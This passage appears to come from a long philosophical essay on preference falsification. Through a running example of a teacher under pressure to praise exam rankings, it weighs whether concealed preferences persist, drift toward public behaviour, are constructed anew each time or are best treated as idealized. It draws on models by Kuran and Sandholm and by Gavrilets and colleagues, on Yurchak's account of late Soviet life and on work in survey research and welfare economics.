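Kuran and Sandholm give two reasons for expecting preferences to follow behavior. The first, for which they cite psychological experiments, is that people tend to persuade themselves of what they do. The second is that children learn from what their parents do as well as from what their parents say they want. The second reason affects how to interpret the equations, because each "person" in them stands for a whole family line. The line's preference can move from 0.9 to 0.2 because a mother changed her mind, or because she never did and her daughter grew up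 watching her behave as if she had. Only the mother's change of mind would show that concealment alters the preference of the person who conceals it.

### What silence does to an attitude

In *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026) present a more recent model in which people can choose to say nothing. They wanted to explain why people so often misjudge what others think, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Unlike in many earlier models, private attitudes can change as well as public opinions. Each person has an action, a private attitude and a belief about other people's average attitude, and all three change together.

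A person can support an old norm (y = −1), support a new one (y = 1) or stay silent (y = 0). Her private attitude x lies somewhere between −1 and 1, and so does z, her estimate of the average attitude of others. She chooses the action with the highest payoff:

payoff = b·y − c·|y| + k₁·x·y + k₂·z·y

The new norm brings a benefit b, and taking either side reduces her payoff by c. The last two terms reward her for agreeing with her own attitude and with what she thinks others want. Let praise for the exam lists be 1 and criticism −1. Suppose b and c are both 0.2, as in the authors' main simulations, k₁ and k₂ are both 0.5, and everyone thinks the staff average is 0.8.

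| | Payoff from praise | Payoff from silence | Payoff from criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild critic (x = −0.3) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Strong critic (x = −0.9) | −0.05 | 0 | −0.35 |

The mild critic falsifies her preference and the strong critic says nothing. Their attitudes then change according to this rule, in which Y is the average behavior of those who take a side:

new x = x + α(y − x) + β·|Y|·(Y − x) + γ·b

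The α term represents cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's attitude, and pulls the attitude toward the action. The β term pulls the attitude toward what others are visibly doing, and the γ term pulls it toward whatever benefits the person. Her beliefs about others follow a similar rule, moving toward her own attitude and the behavior she sees.

The α term pulls the mild critic toward sincere praise. It pulls the strong critic toward 0, because the model represents silence and indifference by the same number, so her silence makes her care less even before anyone else influences her. This is a strong assumption about self-censorship. Elford's secret atheist, Deborah, isn't expressing neutrality by keeping quiet, and it is unclear why her silence should make her neutral.

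After 25,000 rounds of simulation, attitudes gather in up to three sharp peaks, at the old norm, the new norm and indifference. Preference falsification has disappeared, although some people may still be silent if speaking is very burdensome. Unlike the single group in Kuran and Sandholm's model, this population can stay divided. People who start out strongly attached to the old norm may keep supporting it openly, which strengthens their attachment. But neither model allows for people who still secretly dissent in the long run.

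The long run may last centuries, however. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that 500 rounds could correspond to between 10 and 40 years for a subject people encounter weekly or monthly, such as abortion. At that rate, 25,000 rounds would take at least five centuries. Falsification declines along the way, but many people could spend their whole lives hiding an opinion before the population settled down. They also assume that behavior changes private attitudes more slowly in "tight" cultures, where norms are strict and dissent is punished. If they are right, hidden opinions may last longest in those cultures.

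### Drift as an assumption

Both models contain an equation that makes preferences follow behavior. The disappearance of hidden dissent results largely from that equation, so none of this shows that real preferences follow behavior. A defender of the persistence view could set the rate of change of x to zero, keep the rest of Kuran and Sandholm's model, and get a teacher who compromises in public forever while privately remaining at 0.9.

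The models would gain support from correctly predicting something not built into them. For example, Kuran and Sandholm's model predicts that Black service members' preferences should be closer to those of the military as a whole than Black civilians' preferences are to those of other civilians, because the American armed forces are much less segregated than civilian life. Kuran and Sandholm cite research that finds this pattern, but acknowledge that it arises partly because people choose whether to enlist. The pattern also concerns broad cultural preferences, which may change more easily than an opinion someone is deliberately protecting.

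Gavrilets and colleagues have no data of their own and say that researchers still need to estimate the model's parameters from surveys or experiments. They do show that the model can accommodate existing findings. One study of 55 countries found that people misjudged each other's climate attitudes more in loose cultures than in tight ones. In the model, misjudgment in loose cultures rises to a high peak and then falls, so they suggest the study may have caught those cultures near the peak. They may be right, but they could have explained the opposite finding just as easily by supposing that the peak had passed.

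The equations still help state what the two views disagree about. If we add a speed s to Kuran and Sandholm's rule and measure time in years, x changes at the rate s(y − x). If s is 0.1, the teacher's private preference falls from 0.9 to about 0.36 over her twenty years at the school, and she would now vote to keep the lists. If s is 0.01, it falls only to about 0.80, and she would still vote to abolish them. Kuran and Sandholm don't say how long a unit of time lasts, so their model is compatible with either result. Her public behavior wouldn't show which result is right either, because it would also move toward her colleagues' if her private preference stayed the same and the pressure on her grew.

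## The view that there was never one definite preference

The persistence and change views disagree about what happened to the teacher's private preference, but both assume she had one. Kuran's formula represents that preference as a number, such as 0.9, and defenders of the construction view doubt that such a number ever existed. If people form preferences as they express them, those preferences may differ from one occasion to the next. The teacher could then praise the lists on Monday and wince at them on Tuesday without hiding anything on either day.

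### Voting for the resolution

The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak grew up in the Soviet Union and left in 1990. His book *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006) is about the last generation to come of age under Soviet rule. Like Kuran, he wanted to explain why hardly anyone saw the collapse coming. Kuran argues that people were hiding their dislike of the system, but Yurchak thinks most of them had no such dislike to hide. In Meduza's *It's impossible for the system not to change* (2022), he said that people were ready for change without realizing it, because they had never thought about it.

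Yurchak's main idea is the "performative shift," which he based on the philosopher John Austin's work on language. A sentence can describe something, and saying it can also do something, as when a bride says "I do." Yurchak calls these the constative and performative meanings. He argues that after Stalin's death the performative meaning of official Soviet language came to matter much more than the constative one. People had to repeat the correct form, but few cared whether the speaker meant it literally.

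One of Yurchak's cases is a meeting of the Komsomol, the Communist youth league, where someone asks, "Do you support the resolution?" and everybody votes yes. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 2006, explains that Yurchak takes the question to mean "Do you understand that we have to keep the ritual going?" and to have nothing to do with the resolution. Local secretaries often appealed to friendship, since a quick vote let everyone get on with what they wanted to do. Masha, a high-school committee member in Kaliningrad, wrote the official language so well that she often couldn't explain in her own words what she had written.

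If Yurchak is right, people who raised their hands at such a meeting were not expressing a view on the resolution, so their votes were not false statements and do not imply that they privately opposed it. Many may never have considered whether they were for or against it.

They did have other convictions, which could conflict with the official line. Alexandr, from Novosibirsk, called building communism the task of his life and regularly bought rock records on the black market. When he heard that a Soviet professor of aesthetics considered rock trivial, he defended it in a letter to a friend, in flawless official language. If the persistence view is right, friends should drop that language when they write to each other. Alexandr is unlikely to have used it out of fear that someone would open the letter, since the letter defended rock music.

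Yurchak calls this way of living "being *vnye*," from the Russian for "outside." People took part in Soviet institutions but gave their own meaning to what they did there. In a 2023 interview with Radio Svoboda, translated as *Alexei Yurchak*, he rejected the idea that everyone had been pretending. People wear different masks in different settings, he said, and are no more real in one than in another. For example, nobody tells a friend who has been seriously ill how terrible they look. They aren't hiding the truth when they say something else, because they are speaking to support the friend.

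The example doesn't help him much, because the speaker knows how the friend looks even if the speaker isn't deceiving anyone. Similarly, a voter may have had an opinion of the resolution even if the raised hand wasn't a lie about it.

### Indifference or effort

Platt and Nathans (2011), in *Socialist in Form, Indeterminate in Content*, think Yurchak mistakes repression for indifference. Inna told him that her friends never talked about dissidents because everyone understood everything and the subject was not interesting. Platt and Nathans object that he takes this account, which she gave after the Soviet collapse, more or less at face value. They also checked a quotation he borrowed from another anthropologist, Nancy Ries. In 1985 a woman told Ries that the dissident Andrei Sakharov "doesn't exist for us." Yurchak reports that she said it with sincerity and passion, but Ries wrote that she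 said it smugly.

Another of his informants, Olesya, recalled a fellow student whose constant skeptical remarks repelled her. She explained that she had nothing to say to him because she did not want to analyze things as he did, though she could have. Platt and Nathans conclude that staying "outside" took constant effort. That counts against simple indifference, but it doesn't establish that Olesya had a hidden opinion, since she may have been working to avoid forming one.

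Their best evidence for a definite view is a short story. In Natalia Baranskaia's "A Week Like Any Other" (1969), an overworked scientist and mother has to attend political education classes. The manuscript contained a longer scene in which the scientist passionately describes the burdens on working mothers and demands to be released from the classes. The magazine's editors cut it, Baranskaia acquiesced, and she restored it when she republished the story in 1989. She had written the complaint down twenty years before she could print it, so she can't have discovered it only when the pressure lifted. But one writer's manuscript can't show how many of her readers had a complaint as definite as hers.

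Yurchak has a partial answer to the charge that he trusted people's memories. He told Kurg in *Interview with Alexei Yurchak* that people usually misremember in the other direction, exaggerating their opposition as Kuran warned. The texts they had written in Soviet times, sometimes including private diaries, showed a quieter alienation. He had also collected letters and diaries from the period by advertising in newspapers. Material like Alexandr's letter is therefore better evidence for his view than Inna's recollection.

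His informants may also be unrepresentative. Kormina, in *A Review of Alexei Yurchak, Eto bylo navsegda, poka ne konchilos*, notes that his typical subject is a Leningrader with an engineering degree who saw the Komsomol as a way to get ahead. Such people had good reason not to examine their opinions of it closely. Lipovetsky, in *Intelligentsia and cynicism*, interprets the same behavior as cynicism, using Yurchak's image of a Komsomol meeting where members vote for repressive resolutions while secretly reading Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*. He also quotes the sociologist Oleg Kharkhordin, who thought that a double life was normal for Soviet people because they had become individuals by learning to switch between an official and an intimate face. This would support the construction view, since the pressure would have had no single self to divide, but the members reading Solzhenitsyn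 did know which of their two activities to conceal.

Yurchak's account of how the shift began is also open to dispute. He thinks Stalin had stood outside official language as its master, and that the shift began when his death left it without one. The shift may instead have grown out of a tension already in Stalinist ideology. Either origin is compatible with what Yurchak reports about the 1970s and 1980s.

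He seems less sure of the construction view when he discusses Russians' attitudes to the war in Ukraine. In the Radio Svoboda interview, he said that the vast majority are neither for it nor against it but somewhere in between. He also said that very many people who now tell pollsters they are busy would say, "Yes, actually I'm against it," if they could hear from other opponents and join them. That is close to Kuran's account of 1989. The two remarks are compatible only if people would form their opposition at that point, and he doesn't say whether they would be forming it or admitting to it. He also expected answers to depend on the question. He thought many people would agree that the West had behaved badly, and that most of them would reject the bombing of Ukrainian cities.

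### Answers that change without any pressure

Survey researchers have found similar instability among people with nothing to fear. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

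The timing of the changes mattered more to Converse than their number. If 65 percent of people are on the same side after two years because the rest have really changed their minds, further changes at the same rate should lower the figure to about 55 percent after four. If instead 30 percent have firm opinions and the rest answer at random each time, the figure will stay at 65 percent however long the interval. On one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on the question and that the others were answering more or less at random, giving what he called "non-attitudes."

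Later researchers thought Converse had gone too far. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions, which people with steady opinions might answer differently on different days. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions on the same subject and found much steadier opinions. Converse's case is therefore strongest for remote issues that people seldom think about. It is weaker for the exam lists, which hang in a corridor that the teacher walks down every working day.

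John Zaller, another American political scientist, gave an explanation that fits her better. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that most people hold a mixture of considerations, many of them conflicting, and answer a question using whichever ones come to mind. One of his examples was a 1948 survey that asked Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed to work in the United States. Just over a third said yes. The share was almost three quarters among people who had first been asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, because that question had reminded them of fairness.

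Suppose the teacher has ten considerations about the lists, seven of them against, and answers from whichever three occur to her. She will oppose the lists about 82 percent of the time, and will take the same side on two occasions about 70 percent of the time. If her considerations are split five and five, she is equally likely to favor or oppose them. Fear could affect her answers even if she always gave them honestly, because after twenty years of hearing only praise for the lists, she may think of the points in their favor first.

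Zaller's account leaves more for an investigator to find than Converse's does. The teacher has no single stored answer, but seven of her ten considerations are against the lists. An investigator who could question her often enough, in different ways, might discover this.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein found contradictions that were too regular to be random. In experiments they published in 1971, they offered people pairs of bets such as these:

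| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99 percent | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33 percent | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 73 percent of participants did this for every pair in which they chose the safer bet. Slovic proposed that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws more attention to the odds. The participants had no reason to conceal which bet they liked, and neither method obviously reveals a true preference.

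Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers playing for money in a Las Vegas casino, so it wasn't confined to students with nothing at stake. People who compare AI outputs can also contradict their own earlier ratings, and in experiments on "choice blindness" people defend options they had rejected. But few people have had to put a price on such a bet, so Slovic's work is good evidence that people construct preferences when the task is unfamiliar, and much weaker evidence about opinions they have discussed for years. His two bets are also worth almost the same, so a person who wavers between them might still consistently prefer either one to losing $50.

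### Preferences as attributions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account is more radical because it concerns what a preference is. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a method of predicting someone's behavior by treating them as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An observer who sees a man take an umbrella and predicts that he will open it outside is crediting him with a belief that it is raining and a desire to stay dry. For Dennett, to have that belief and desire is simply to be someone whose behavior this method predicts reliably and in detail. The brain need not contain a separate item that makes the attribution true.

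Ross and Wang (2025) apply this account to Kuran in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*. They object to treating preferences as hidden inner states that an observer has to infer. On their view, people attribute preferences to one another, and learn as children to attribute them to themselves, to understand and coordinate behavior. These attributions make people look somewhat more consistent than they are. No brain scan could find a preference, because preferences depend partly on a person's history and social surroundings.

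Ross and Wang therefore treat Kuran's "private" preference as an idealization. The preferences that matter in his cases are usually private only in a relative sense, since people express them to family members or others who share them. Scott's hidden transcript is similar, but he thought people preserve their opinions in such company, while Ross and Wang think they may first acquire them there. They suggest that people on right-wing internet forums who later openly supported radical parties probably had no identifiable preferences on the forums' main themes until other members gave them an environment in which to form them. This is a conjecture, and they offer no record of what the members thought before they joined.

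Ross and Wang's clearest case of an absent preference is a college student who drinks heavily because she believes most other students do. They say there need not be any fact about whether she thinks students *should* drink like this. Nobody has asked her, and she hasn't asked herself. But they contrast her with people who falsify their preferences, since falsifiers know they are saying contradictory things to different groups. So their account doesn't imply that falsifiers have no preference to hide.

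It also allows for a preference that has never shown itself. Ross and Wang let attributions rest on hypothetical questions and choices as well as actual ones. A teacher who had never spoken against the lists could still be against them if she would vote to abolish them in a secret ballot. Her preference would consist partly in what she would do if she had the chance.

### When half of the evidence points each way

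The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes cases in which it is not quite right to say either that someone believes something or that they don't. His paper *In-Between Believing* (2001) treats belief as fitting a pattern of dispositions, which include what a person would say, do, feel and conclude. Someone who is slowly forgetting an old roommate's surname may recognize it on a list but be unable to recall it when asked, and at some stage it is no longer clear whether they know it. In later work, Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a Black student makes a clever remark. On his account, once we know everything about how she thinks and acts, there is no further question about what she really believes.

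Schwitzgebel's reasoning about belief also applies to preferences. The next table describes two versions of the teacher, each of whom is for the lists in four situations and against them in four others.

| Situation | Risky to criticize the lists? | First teacher | Second teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| She speaks at a staff meeting | Yes | For | For |
| A parent asks about the lists | Yes | For | For |
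| A crying pupil asks whether her rank matters | Yes | For | Against |
| The head proposes ranking her youngest class | Yes | For | Against |
| She talks to her husband | No | Against | For |
| She votes in a secret ballot | No | Against | For |
| She is alone and sees who came last | No | Against | Against |
| A friend abroad is choosing a school for her son | No | Against | Against |

Unlike the teacher in the original case, the first teacher, who complains to her husband, has a hidden preference. "She likes the lists" and "she dislikes the lists" each predict only four of her eight responses, but "she dislikes the lists and hides it when criticism is risky" predicts all eight. An even split therefore isn't enough to show that there is no answer to whether she likes them. Schwitzgebel's approach gives the same result, because her fear explains away the praise that doesn't fit the pattern.

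The same description predicts only four of the second teacher's responses, which is no better than the other two. She supports the lists when she thinks about them as a policy and opposes them when she thinks about a particular child. Knowing this is enough to predict everything she does, but even an investigator who knew everything about her couldn't answer whether she wants the lists.

Kuran's definition seems to give her a definite preference for the lists, since she would vote for them in a secret ballot, but only because this reading picks out one of the eight situations. If the ballot paper carried a photograph of the pupil who came last, she might vote the other way, under just as little pressure.

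### The informer and the spouse

The construction view has the most trouble explaining people who know they are lying. Suppose a woman tells an informer at work that she admires the government, and the same evening tells her husband that she despises it. If neither statement reflects her real preference more than the other, she has only presented herself differently to two people, yet she knows she lied to the informer.

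That is hard to believe, because the two statements depend on her fear in different ways. If she learned that the informer had been dismissed, she would stop praising the government at work. If she learned that her husband had become an informer, she would stop criticizing it at home and would be frightened about what she had already said. If the informer at work turned out to be a secret dissident, she might be embarrassed, but she would have no similar reason to worry. To lie successfully, she also has to keep track of what she thinks so that she doesn't say it by accident.

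Dennett's account handles this case well. If we suppose that she despises the government and is afraid of informers, we can predict both statements and how she would react to each discovery. If we suppose instead that she admires it at work and despises it at home, we can explain the two statements equally well, but not why she would be frightened. The case therefore counts against Yurchak's remark about masks, at least as a general rule.

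A defender of the construction view could reply that her husband is an audience too, and that if he is a committed dissident, she may exaggerate her contempt to please him. That possibility gives the investigator a reason to look for evidence beyond what she says in her kitchen, but not yet a reason to conclude that there is no definite preference to find.

Her preference may still be definite on some questions and not others. She can be certain that she despises the government and have no idea whether she wants private factories or a reformed Communist Party. Platt and Nathans report that once Soviet citizens could speak freely, their aspirations were nationalist, religious, liberal and neocommunist, with little in common beyond a wish for a "normal society." If a pollster had secretly asked her about privatization ten years earlier, she might have answered sincerely and then given a different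 answer the following week.

The original teacher is harder to compare with this woman, because she praises the lists even to her husband and says nothing different to anyone else. If she still stops herself from criticizing the lists when she is with him, she is holding back something definite. If she has no criticism to hold back, she may have changed her mind, or she may be like the second teacher in the table, who would vote to keep the lists on the same day that she told a crying pupil to ignore them.

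## The view that the true preference is what a person would want under better conditions

Even if the teacher has no settled opinion of the exam lists today, an investigator could ask what she would want if she were well informed, unafraid and thinking clearly. On the idealization view, the answer is her true preference, whether or not she secretly holds it now. Kuran's definition already corrects for one bad condition, social pressure. Economists working on other problems have proposed correcting for other conditions.

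### Harsanyi's true preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true preferences. Her manifest preferences are the ones her behavior shows, even if they rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or an emotion that clouds her judgment. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for a rational choice.

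Suppose the teacher sincerely supports the lists because she thinks they make weaker pupils work harder, but the school's records show that those pupils' marks fall. If she would oppose the lists on learning this, her true preference is already against them, although she is hiding nothing. If the records instead show marks rising, her dislike of the lists at twenty-five may have been the mistake. In neither case could an investigator find her true preference by looking for something she conceals.

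Harsanyi's definition of a true preference concerns what a person would want in circumstances that may never arise, and she may have no trace of that preference now. He sometimes wrote as if the true preference were already inside the person, though his definition doesn't require this. He thought that when someone wants a thing that is bad for him, that want must conflict with "his own preferences at some deeper level." He also thought that malice and envy could count as true preferences and still deserve no weight in moral decisions.

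His conditions don't remove the pressure on the teacher. They would correct for panic, but she may be calm. If she has worked out that criticizing the lists would keep her from being promoted, she is well informed and reasoning carefully, and an ideally rational version of her might praise them in the same words. The idealization view can deal with censorship only if freedom from pressure is added as a separate condition.

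### Setting aside suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, begin with the choices people actually make. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an "ancillary condition," a feature of the situation, such as the order of the options, that may affect a person's choice but that an analyst treats as irrelevant to her welfare. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if, roughly, she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices between two options vary with the ancillary conditions, the method does not rank them unless there is a reason to set some of the choices aside.

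Bernheim and Rangel treat a choice as suspect mainly when the person processed information incorrectly and so misperceived her options. For instance, her attention or memory may have failed, or she may have misjudged the consequences. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they wanted to step in front of a car. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a suspect choice that contradicts the person's non-suspect choices.

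Suppose the teacher votes to keep the lists when the vote is by show of hands, but to abolish them when the ballot is secret. An analyst must first decide whether being watched is an ancillary condition or changes the options themselves. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else decided for her. The lists would hang in the same corridor, but she wouldn't have to raise her hand or fear a penalty for it. By that test, being watched is an ancillary condition, and her two votes conflict.

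It isn't clear that the method allows an analyst to ignore the show of hands, which would be the obvious remedy. In the meeting she understands both options, remembers what happened to colleagues who criticized the lists, and correctly predicts that the same would happen to her, so she isn't making a mistake like the visitor who looks the wrong way. An analyst could sensibly add a rule that threats disqualify a choice, but that would be a separate rule about coercion, since Bernheim and Rangel's is about information.

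By Bernheim and Rangel's own test, the secret ballot may be the more suspect of the two votes. After twenty years of hearing only praise for the lists, the teacher may not remember the objections when she marks her ballot. If both votes are suspect, the analyst can't rely on either. For people whose own choices can't be used, such as those with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. The teacher's stand-in might be someone at a school that has lists but doesn't punish critics. But the stand-in could be someone who resembles the teacher now, at forty-five, or someone who resembled her at twenty-five and then spent twenty years speaking freely. These two people might well vote differently.

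### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the whole project of correcting people's choices to find what they really prefer. They argue that it treats a person as a rational chooser with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they become behavior. Psychologists can explain many of the supposed distortions, such as the effects of hunger or a prominent display, but nobody has described the mental process that is supposed to produce the coherent preferences underneath.

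Their main example is a man called Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. To find Joe's true preference, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to work out from these facts how much health matters compared with enjoyment. If so, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination and taking whatever is at the front. Joe's choices would then depend on the display even under ideal conditions, and he would have no true preference between cake and fruit.

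They also discuss a real person who tried to correct his own preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage considered four gambles, which he later described as lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
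| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

At first Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. This troubled him because, as the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes within each pair, so by his own theory they shouldn't affect the choice. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 the same as gamble 4. He therefore had to change one of his preferences. He asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000, decided he wouldn't, and switched to gamble 3.

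Savage thought he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues agree that he found preferences he could accept, but see no reason to think his was the only correct way to remove the inconsistency. He could also have kept his preference for gamble 4 and switched to gamble 2. Either change would have made his preferences consistent, so the requirement of consistency couldn't show which preference was mistaken.

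The teacher could face a similar choice. Suppose she supports the lists but believes that they discourage weaker pupils and that a school should never discourage them. She could become consistent by opposing the lists or by deciding that some discouragement is acceptable. A colleague would therefore learn little about her "real" view from knowing that it must be consistent.

Infante and colleagues don't object to correcting preferences for practical purposes. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign a single address to someone who has two homes, and can do so without claiming to have discovered where that person really lives. They think economists could treat corrected preferences the same way.

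### Replies to the objection

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the idea of corrected preferences in *On the Econ within* (2016). He argued that an observer can sometimes identify a person's corrected preference without imagining an inner agent. For example, if Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, the observer can conclude that health matters more to him than sweets and that he would prefer fruit.

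Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe may weigh things differently in different places. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which of these moments shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when he gives it. This is a good reply when a person's regrets point both ways, but it is weaker when they all point one way. If the teacher regretted her praise for the lists every evening for twenty years and never regretted a criticism, it would be strange to give her view in the evenings no more weight than her view in staff meetings.

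Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, defends a revised version of his method that doesn't need an inner agent. He doubts that people carry complete preferences in their heads. He thinks it more likely that they weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. This is close to the construction view, but Bernheim still thinks people can make mistakes. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a closed yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. It contains pears, so she misses the apples in the red box. An observer can establish that she is wrong about what the boxes contain without deciding whether her preferences among fruits are right.

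If well-informed choices still conflict, Bernheim leaves the conflict unresolved. When someone's selling price for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is put, he concludes only that they value it at between $3 and $5. If the teacher has forgotten what the lists do to weaker pupils, her support may be a mistake like Norma's. But if she knows what they do and her vote still depends on how someone asks her, Bernheim's method doesn't determine which vote she truly prefers.

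Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, thinks this approach survives the objection but more ambitious ones face a dilemma. If corrected preferences are real mental states, people act against their own better judgment whenever they choose inconsistently, which is implausible. If the preferences are hypothetical, they may have nothing to do with what the person wants. Someone might have no desire to read if she already knew everything in every library, but that doesn't show whether she wants to read now. Thoma suggests that an idealized preference would avoid this problem if the person could reach it by reasoning well from what she already cares about.

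Bernheim answered Sugden's criticisms again in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), and Sugden stood by them in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. Together, the objection and the replies leave a modest version of the idealization view, in which some people have a determinate idealized preference on some questions. Nobody should assume in advance that the teacher has one about the lists.

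### When the pressure is supposed to have stopped

Censorship adds a difficulty that these economists' examples mostly lack. Shouting "Look right!" to the visitor at the curb corrects her mistake without changing her past or who she is, but removing every effect of twenty years of pressure on the teacher means describing a different life.

As with the two readings of Kuran's definition, an investigator could suppose either that the pressure ended this morning or that it never existed. The first supposition gives roughly her present unobserved preference. The second gives the opinion she would hold at forty-five after a career of arguing about the lists freely. That opinion differs from her earlier preference because she has had twenty more years to think, and from her later free preference because that would belong to someone who had lived through the pressure.

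A defender of the idealization view might hope that full information would make the two answers match. If the pressure ended this morning, someone could tell the teacher every fact and argument she would have heard in the freer life. This would help if she supports the lists only because nobody has mentioned the objections for years, but not necessarily if the pressure has also changed how much she cares about different pupils.

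Suppose that in a class of thirty, the lists raise the marks of the twenty stronger pupils by 3 points each and lower those of the ten weaker pupils by 5 points each. The stronger pupils gain 60 points in total and the weaker ones lose 50. The teacher has spent years judging the school by its overall results, as loyal staff do, and she gives every point the same weight. In the freer life, she has spent many lunch hours with colleagues who worry about the weaker pupils, and she counts each point for a weaker pupil as 1.5 points.

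| When the pressure ended | Gain to stronger pupils | Loss to weaker pupils, as she weighs it | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| This morning | 60 | 50 | Keep the lists |
| Before her career began | 60 | 75 | Abolish the lists |

Both versions of her know all the figures, have nothing to fear and can do the arithmetic. They disagree because they give different weight to the weaker pupils, and the vote changes when that weight passes 1.2. Harsanyi's conditions don't determine the weight, just as SuperReasoner's knowledge doesn't determine how much he should care about his health.

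The first version changes the least about the teacher, which is one reason to prefer it. It also fits Thoma's suggestion, since it starts from what she cares about now. But if the pressure has shaped what she cares about, this version keeps the effects that the investigator wanted to remove. The second version removes those effects, but it also removes twenty years of her actual life, including whatever she learned for reasons unrelated to the pressure. More than one life also fits its description. Without the pressure, she might have had lunch with people who defended the lists, or the staff might have abolished the lists in her third year and left her with no reason to think about them since.

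The gap between the two can be much wider than it is for the teacher. Suppose that Kuran's Jew in Spain, who pretended to be a Christian for fear of the Inquisition, has a grandson who grows up as a sincere Christian and knows nothing of his family's past. The grandson would still go to church if the Inquisition ended today, but he would probably have grown up Jewish if it had never existed. Few people would say that he secretly wants to practice Judaism, even though he probably would want to if nobody had ever threatened his family.

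The date when the pressure is supposed to have stopped doesn't always matter. Havel's greengrocer has no interest in the slogan in his window, so he would take the sign down if the pressure ended this morning, and would never have put it up if there had been no pressure. An investigator could borrow Bernheim and Rangel's idea of unambiguous choice and report an idealized preference only when the answer is the same for every reasonable date. By that rule, the greengrocer's idealized preference is for a window without the sign. The teacher in the last table has no idealized preference about the lists until someone chooses a date.

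## Whether hiding and changing can be told apart

A teacher who still dislikes the exam lists and one who has come to like them can behave identically while criticism is dangerous. The persistence view and the change view therefore explain the same behavior differently. Whether an investigator can tell which explanation is right depends on the available evidence and on what the investigator assumes about fear and habit.

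### Ten years of the same answer

Suppose opinions of the lists run from −10, for someone desperate to abolish them, to +10, for someone desperate to keep them. The teacher starts at −4, a moderate dislike, but tells anyone who asks that she is at +6, because the school rewards that answer. In case A, her preference stays at −4. In case B, it closes a fifth of its remaining distance to +6 each year, much as in Kuran and Sandholm's model, except that her public answer never moves. The distance is 10 points at first, so after n years her preference in case B is:

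x(n) = 6 − 10 · 0.8ⁿ

| Years of pressure | What she says | Preference in case A | Preference in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | −4 | −4.0 |
| 1 | +6 | −4 | −2.0 |
| 3 | +6 | −4 | +0.9 |
| 5 | +6 | −4 | +2.7 |
| 10 | +6 | −4 | +4.9 |

In case B she stops disliking the lists during the third year, but nothing she says shows it. The two cases are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same data, as long as the data consist of her answers under constant pressure. Asking her for another ten years, or asking a thousand colleagues under the same pressure, wouldn't help. An investigator who began by thinking case A three times as likely as case B should still think so after hearing +6 every year, because both cases made that answer certain.

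Now suppose a new head arrives and criticism becomes safe. If the teacher immediately says what she thinks, she answers −4 in case A and +4.9 in case B, so this one answer distinguishes the two explanations, which ten years of guarded answers could not do.

This works only if the pressure has really gone. If the new head hates the lists, a teacher who has sincerely come to like them has a reason to say −4. Similarly, Kuran expected that after a revolution people would exaggerate how long they had opposed the old order.

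### How the equivalence returns

People may not start speaking freely as soon as it becomes safe. Suppose the teacher still answers +6 when the new head arrives, then +4.0 after one year, +2.4 after two and +1.1 after three. Her answers are moving toward opposition, but two different histories could produce them.

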